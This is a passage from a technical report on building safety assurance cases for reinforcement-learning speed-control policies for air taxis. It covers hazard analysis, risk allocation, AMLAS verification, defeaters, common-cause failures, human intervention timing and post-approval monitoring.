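| The calculation finds the best choice for the stated model | No, training can stop at a poor policy, and a second run gives a different one |
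| Engineers can inspect the stored logic | Partly, since they can test any input but cannot list them all |
| Encounter models come from radar records | Not yet for air taxis, which have hardly any traffic to record |
| An older system provides the comparison | Only if developers agree on a good fixed rule as the benchmark |
| Every manufacturer uses the same logic | Not if each operator trains its own policy |

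The second row shows the main technical difference. If an ACAS X advisory looks wrong, engineers can check whether the costs, the aircraft model or the spacing of the table caused it, then correct the problem and recalculate. A trained policy may also give a poor advisory because training did not find a better policy. ACAS X also interpolates between table entries, so a cost always lies between those of its neighbours. A network has no comparable guarantee, and its advice can change abruptly within a small range of inputs.

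ACAS X also intervenes so rarely that most flights never receive an instruction from it, and a pilot normally carries out any it does issue. Testing it on isolated pairs of aircraft was therefore reasonable, but such tests would not be enough for a policy that issues advisories to every aircraft every few seconds.

The last row depends more on choice than on technology. A standards body could publish one frozen speed policy for everyone, with its weights and test cases, as RTCA did with the tables. Regulators would have to examine only one network, and no drone would encounter an untested combination of policies. But operators could no longer tune their own fleets, and a flaw in the policy would affect all of them at once. They would also have to install each new version at the same time, or show that the old and new versions can safely share a merge.

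## What would a complete assurance case contain?

No standard yet covers a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so a developer has to make its own safety argument to the regulator. An assurance case, also called a safety case, sets out that argument. It starts with the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence. The case below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a regulator's template.

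### The controller and the main claim

Suppose an operator flies air taxis along one-way corridors that merge and cross at a single height. Every taxi carries the same frozen network, which decides every four seconds whether to slow down, hold speed or accelerate. Four protections surround it:

- A planner holds taxis on the ground so that no more than five reach any merge or crossing in 200 seconds.
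- A checker, which people wrote and proved correct, can replace an advisory.
- A collision avoidance system with its own sensor can command a climb or descent.
- A pilot on board can cancel an advisory, and a supervisor on the ground can stop departures.

The taxis cruise at 30 m/s and can slow to 20 m/s, braking at 1 m/s². They should stay 300 m apart, and an approach within 150 m counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

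The main claim is that the controller causes at most one collision per 10 million flight hours, provided that traffic, routes, position errors and software versions stay within stated limits. The operator must therefore also show that it can detect when any of these conditions falls outside its limits.

### Finding the hazards

Aviation engineers usually evaluate safety with ARP4761, a recommended practice for aircraft and their systems. SkyGrid's *Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that this method assesses one aircraft at a time, so it cannot properly account for a ground service that sends the same wrong information to many aircraft. SkyGrid plans to sell ground services, but its point applies equally to a single neural network installed in every air taxi.

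The company suggests adding methods that look at the whole operation. One is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which searches for instructions that are dangerous in context, even if every component works. Analysts map who instructs whom and what information comes back, and then consider four ways in which each instruction could cause harm. For "slow down", the results might be:

| Problem | Example |
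|---|---|
| Nobody gives the instruction | Two taxis will reach a merge together, and neither slows down |
| The instruction does harm | A taxi slows down with another 320 m behind it |
| The timing is wrong | The speed change starts 20 seconds before a crossing |
| The duration is wrong | A taxi stays slow after the conflict has passed and arrives in a window that is already full |

*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) applies STPA to flights between London Heliport and Silverstone, with help from the regulator, operators and helicopter pilots. It warns that the last step can produce hundreds of requirements, some redundant. SkyGrid notes that STPA has no structured way to rank them.

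Accident reports can reveal hazards that a diagram misses. Kuo, Xue and Lee (2024) warn in their NASA survey of small-drone hazards, *Survey of Methods for Assessing Safety Compliance of sUAS BVLOS Operations*, that an emergency landing or diversion can itself raise the risk of a collision if others do not notice it. In the corridor network, a taxi that turned back would fly against one-way traffic, a situation absent from the policy's training.

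### Turning hazards into numbers

The illustration uses four hazards: late advisories, wrong advisories, contradictory advisories and a failure shared by every taxi's policy. If the developer allocates a fifth of the permitted risk to each of the first three and the remaining two fifths to the shared failure, the limit for late advisories is 2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour.

Suppose also that the checker misses one dangerous advisory in ten, collision avoidance fails in one of the remaining conflicts in ten, and one NMAC in 15 would be a collision. If *r* is the number of NMACs per flight hour that late advisories would cause with both safeguards off, then

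$$r\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{15}\le 2\times10^{-8}\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\le 3\times10^{-5}.$$

This allows one NMAC per 33,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, the developer would need 100,000 simulated hours without an NMAC. Simulating them would take four or five days on one graphics card at the speed of the Frisco training. The safeguards therefore make the requirement practical to test.

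But the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If one false position causes both to fail, the two factors of ten no longer apply and the limit becomes 100 times as strict. The developer therefore needs as much evidence for the safeguards' independence as for the policy.

Published policies fall well short of even the easier limit, which allows the first three hazards together to cause one NMAC per 11,000 hours. The best pairing that Sharifi and colleagues tested, a learned fleet with a rule-based one, had about one NMAC per 390 hours. That rate is almost 30 times the limit, although it is for delivery drones and a threshold of 100 m.

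### Building the case for the learned part

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process for assuring the learned part of a system. They developed it at the University of York. It has six stages, each of which ends with a written argument:

1. *Scope.* Decide which safety requirements the learned part has to meet, taking account of other protections and the people involved.
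2. *Requirements.* Translate them into something that engineers can measure in the model.
3. *Data.* Specify what the data must cover, and set some aside for verification.
4. *Learning.* Train the model, test it and record the design choices.
5. *Verification.* Have people outside the development team test the model or prove properties of it.
6. *Deployment.* Install the model, test the whole system, and monitor the assumptions behind the case.

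The AMLAS process is thorough. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to automatic braking for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence. But AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so it would not reveal a mistake in the risk calculation above. It also concentrates on supervised learning.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning. The main change is in the third stage, where three plans replace the datasets. The training plan covers the simulator and how episodes start and end. The internal test plan covers how developers check their own model. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see. For the air taxis, that plan might include episodes that start with several taxis already bunched at a merge.

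Imrie and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
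| Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both general tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. A developer who tested only typical traffic could miss a similar weakness at a crowded merge.

The example also contains two mistakes that a reviewer of any assurance case should look for. An average of 15.9 steps does not show that every mission stayed below 20. A success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could be below the required 60%.

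The team also used a computer to check a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. In the printed formulas, the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle" are swapped, so the formulas require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. This is presumably a misprint, because the reported results make sense. But a computer can check a wrong formula without detecting the mistake, which is why AMLAS calls for a written explanation of how each formula matches its requirement.

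An assurance case can also be structured around the *Overarching Properties*, which Paul, Prince and colleagues use in a 2026 report for the FAA to assess a system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. Developers then show that they specified the right behaviour, that the system implements it, and that anything else in the system is harmless. The last part would be especially hard for a speed policy, because nobody can tell which weights keep air taxis apart and which do something else.

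### The evidence and what would defeat it

In assurance work, a *defeater* is anything that weakens or invalidates a claim. The table gives defeaters for the four hazards. The limit of one NMAC per 33,000 flight hours applies separately to each of the first three hazards, with the checker and collision avoidance turned off.

| Requirement | Evidence needed | Published so far | Possible defeater |
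|---|---|---|---|
| *Late advisories* stay within the limit | Simulations of full traffic with measured delays | Many simulations, mostly with instant responses | Real taxis respond more slowly |
| *Wrong advisories* stay within the limit | Hidden tests, searches for likely failures, proofs about the network | Searches and proofs for ACAS X and related systems, but apparently no proofs for a speed policy with attention | The policy meets inputs that nobody tested |
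| *Contradictory advisories* stay within the limit | Simulations with every layer running | Planners with rule-based or learned tactical control, but without collision avoidance | A supplier updates one layer |
| *Common failure:* the checker prevents every NMAC even if all policies give the worst possible advice | Tests that deliberately sabotage every policy at once | Apparently none | The checker uses the same false positions |

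*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter et al., 2026) proposes a standard form for recording defeaters. The form covers what the defeater affects, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, and how to deal with it. One example concerns a drone that combines radio broadcasts, radar and cameras to detect other aircraft. Its assurance case relied on the sensors compensating for one another. When they were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors, and in two of eight test flights the drone began its evasive manoeuvre late.

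A useful defeater is specific enough to check. Gohar and colleagues complain that some published ones amount to "unless it doesn't work". A better one for the air taxis would be that the claim about late advisories fails if more than 1% of taxis take over eight seconds to start slowing down, which the operator can measure in flight. Gohar and colleagues also warn that developers could list trivial defeaters and omit serious ones, so someone independent should write some of the defeaters.

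### When every taxi has the same fault

Suppose two taxis are about to meet at a merge, and either could resolve the conflict. Each policy fails in one such conflict in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both policies fail in one conflict in a million. If a share β of the failures has a common cause, the probability is approximately

$$P(\text{both fail})\approx\beta p+(1-\beta)^2p^2.$$

With *p* at 0.001 and β at 0.1, this comes to about one in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

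Taxis that run the same network may have an even higher β, although they observe the merge from different positions and may not fail together. Simulations in which every aircraft runs the same policy, such as those in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, already include failures that the policy itself causes in two aircraft at once, but not failures from shared causes outside the simulation, such as a corrupted software update.

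*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the wider problem that agents built on the same model share its weaknesses. Experience with ordinary software suggests that giving taxis different networks may not fully solve this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's finding that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recently repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, and these also had many failures in common. Two policies trained in the same simulator would probably share some weaknesses too.

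Aircraft using different policies may also cooperate less well. In the Frisco simulations with two types of drone, about 75% of the remaining NMACs under learned control were between the two companies' fleets. The route layout explains part of this, because each merge joins one route from each company.

A checker that works in a completely different way is therefore a better safeguard than a second network. The sabotage test in the table directly measures the checker's value. If the checker prevents every NMAC while all the policies give the worst possible advice, a bad policy update should not cause one in similar traffic.

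### Does a modular design make approval easier?

SkyGrid argues that developers should build conflict management from separate modules, so that they can certify each one separately instead of one large black box. In its design, a forecaster and a conflict detector find problems and pass them to one of three layers, depending on how much time is left: a strategic planner, a tactical module or a last-resort escape layer. The tactical module can be learned or rule-based.

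If the learned module fails verification, the developer can still keep the planner, the detector and most of the evidence for both.

A module can meet its own requirements and still disrupt another. For example, the tactical module's speed advisories delay air taxis, which disrupts a planner that assumes fixed flight times, like the one in *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*. Replacing the tactical module changes those delays, so the evidence for the planner may no longer apply.

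One solution is to give each module a numerical contract. The tactical module might have to keep its delays below 40 seconds before any merge, and the planner would leave room for delays of that length. If a replacement tactical module met the contract, the developer would not have to reassess the planner from scratch. The developer would still have to simulate the modules together, because a contract covers only the interactions that somebody thought of.

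SkyGrid says that continuous checks stop its layers from giving contradictory advisories to the same aircraft. Instructions to two aircraft can also conflict, for example if the planner reroutes one air taxi into a merge just as the tactical module slows another there. SkyGrid has not yet built a separate escape layer. The tactical module does that job for now, so one fault could disable both layers.

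Chen, Evans and colleagues (2024) found that the performance of a learned policy depends on traffic density. Backup rules may also reach their limit at a lower density than the learned policy. Suppose the rules could safely handle only four taxis per window. If the learned policy failed when the corridor network had its full five, the rules would take over with one taxi too many in each window. Stopping departures would not help the taxis already in the air. The operator could limit traffic to four from the start, but would lose the extra capacity that justified using a learned policy.

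### Can a person step in?

Suppose two taxis will reach a crossing at the same moment, and the policy does nothing. A person intervenes by slowing one from 30 to 20 m/s. Braking takes 10 seconds, so if it starts *T* seconds before the crossing, the taxi will be 10*T* − 50 metres short when the other arrives. Allowing for the movement of both taxis afterwards, their closest distance will be

$$0.83\,(10T-50).$$

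Braking has to start at least 41 seconds before the crossing to keep the aircraft 300 m apart, and at least 23 seconds before it to avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

If an alert appears 60 seconds before the crossing, the supervisor has 19 seconds to notice, understand and respond to it. This might work for a single conflict. But if three alerts appear together and each takes 15 seconds to handle, the third taxi starts braking only 15 seconds before its crossing, too late to avoid an NMAC. A common failure would produce this kind of overload.

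People also become less attentive when automation works well. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a hypothetical case study, describes a trial at the London Area Control Centre in which a frozen policy recommends instructions and a controller can accept, change or override each one. It warns that passive monitoring can weaken the controller's grasp of the traffic, and that reading explanations takes attention away from the traffic too. A sudden drop in the policy's estimate of future reward could serve as a warning signal, but the operator would first have to test how well the estimate predicts real conflicts, because it measures reward rather than safety.

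The pilots on board could help, but each is mainly aware of nearby traffic. A pilot who cancels an unexplained slowdown may create a conflict with an air taxi farther ahead. The assurance case should therefore treat cancellation as a hazard and include simulations of it.

A cautious developer would take no credit for human intervention in the last minute unless trials with real pilots and supervisors supported it. People are better suited to slower decisions, such as closing a corridor or stopping departures. The case should name the person who can suspend the service and the conditions under which they must do so. This will matter more if operators of uncrewed aircraft rely less on people, as SkyGrid's *Enabling Scalable Urban Air Mobility Through Automated Flight Rules* (2026) predicts.

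### Monitoring after approval

The operator has to keep checking the assumptions behind the assurance case. Hawkins and colleagues require a planned response for when an assumption no longer holds. For the corridor network, the operator would measure the number of taxis in each window, the delay before each speed change, position errors and the software version on every aircraft.

Frequent interventions by the checker are another warning sign, and they happen long before a collision. If simulations predict five a month, chance alone would produce 12 or more in only about one month in 180. The operator could agree in advance to reduce traffic whenever the monthly count reaches 12 and keep it low until engineers find the cause.

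AMLAS also requires a log of the model's errors. Imrie and colleagues point out that for reinforcement learning this log has to cover sequences of actions, because a single action may not explain what went wrong. A taxi that comes too close to another at a merge may have made its mistake two minutes earlier, so the log should include the preceding few minutes for every nearby taxi.

These data are useful only if somebody acts on them quickly. NASA's *In-Time System-Wide Safety Assurance (ISSA) Concept of Operations* describes today's airspace system as labour-intensive and hard to scale for urban air mobility. NASA is working with industry on a safety management system designed to respond in time.

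### What to repeat after a change

A change does not invalidate all the evidence, and a well-organised case shows which parts it affects.

| Change | What the developer or operator has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Hidden tests, proofs about the network and simulations of the whole system |
| New operator with the same taxis and policy | Traffic simulations, data-link tests and staff training |
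| New operator with a different policy or aircraft | Hazard analysis, mixed-fleet simulations and a check that the new aircraft brake as the checker assumes |
| New corridor or higher traffic limit | Traffic simulations, the sabotage test and the limits on human workload |
| New planner or collision avoidance software | Tests for contradictory advisories, with all layers running |

A retrained policy needs the most work. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, however small. The checker's proof does not depend on the network's advice, so it still holds if its assumptions about braking and timing have not changed. The hidden tests are harder to reuse, because developers who learn which tests the old policy failed can train the next one to pass them. The verification team therefore needs new scenarios each time.

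A new operator could start with a fixed, published rule while the companies test their learned policies together. The mixed fleets over Frisco did well, but their learned policy had trained with the rule. The existing operator would therefore need to include the new operator's rule in its training traffic, or at least test its frozen policy against the rule, before the new operator's taxis entered the corridors.
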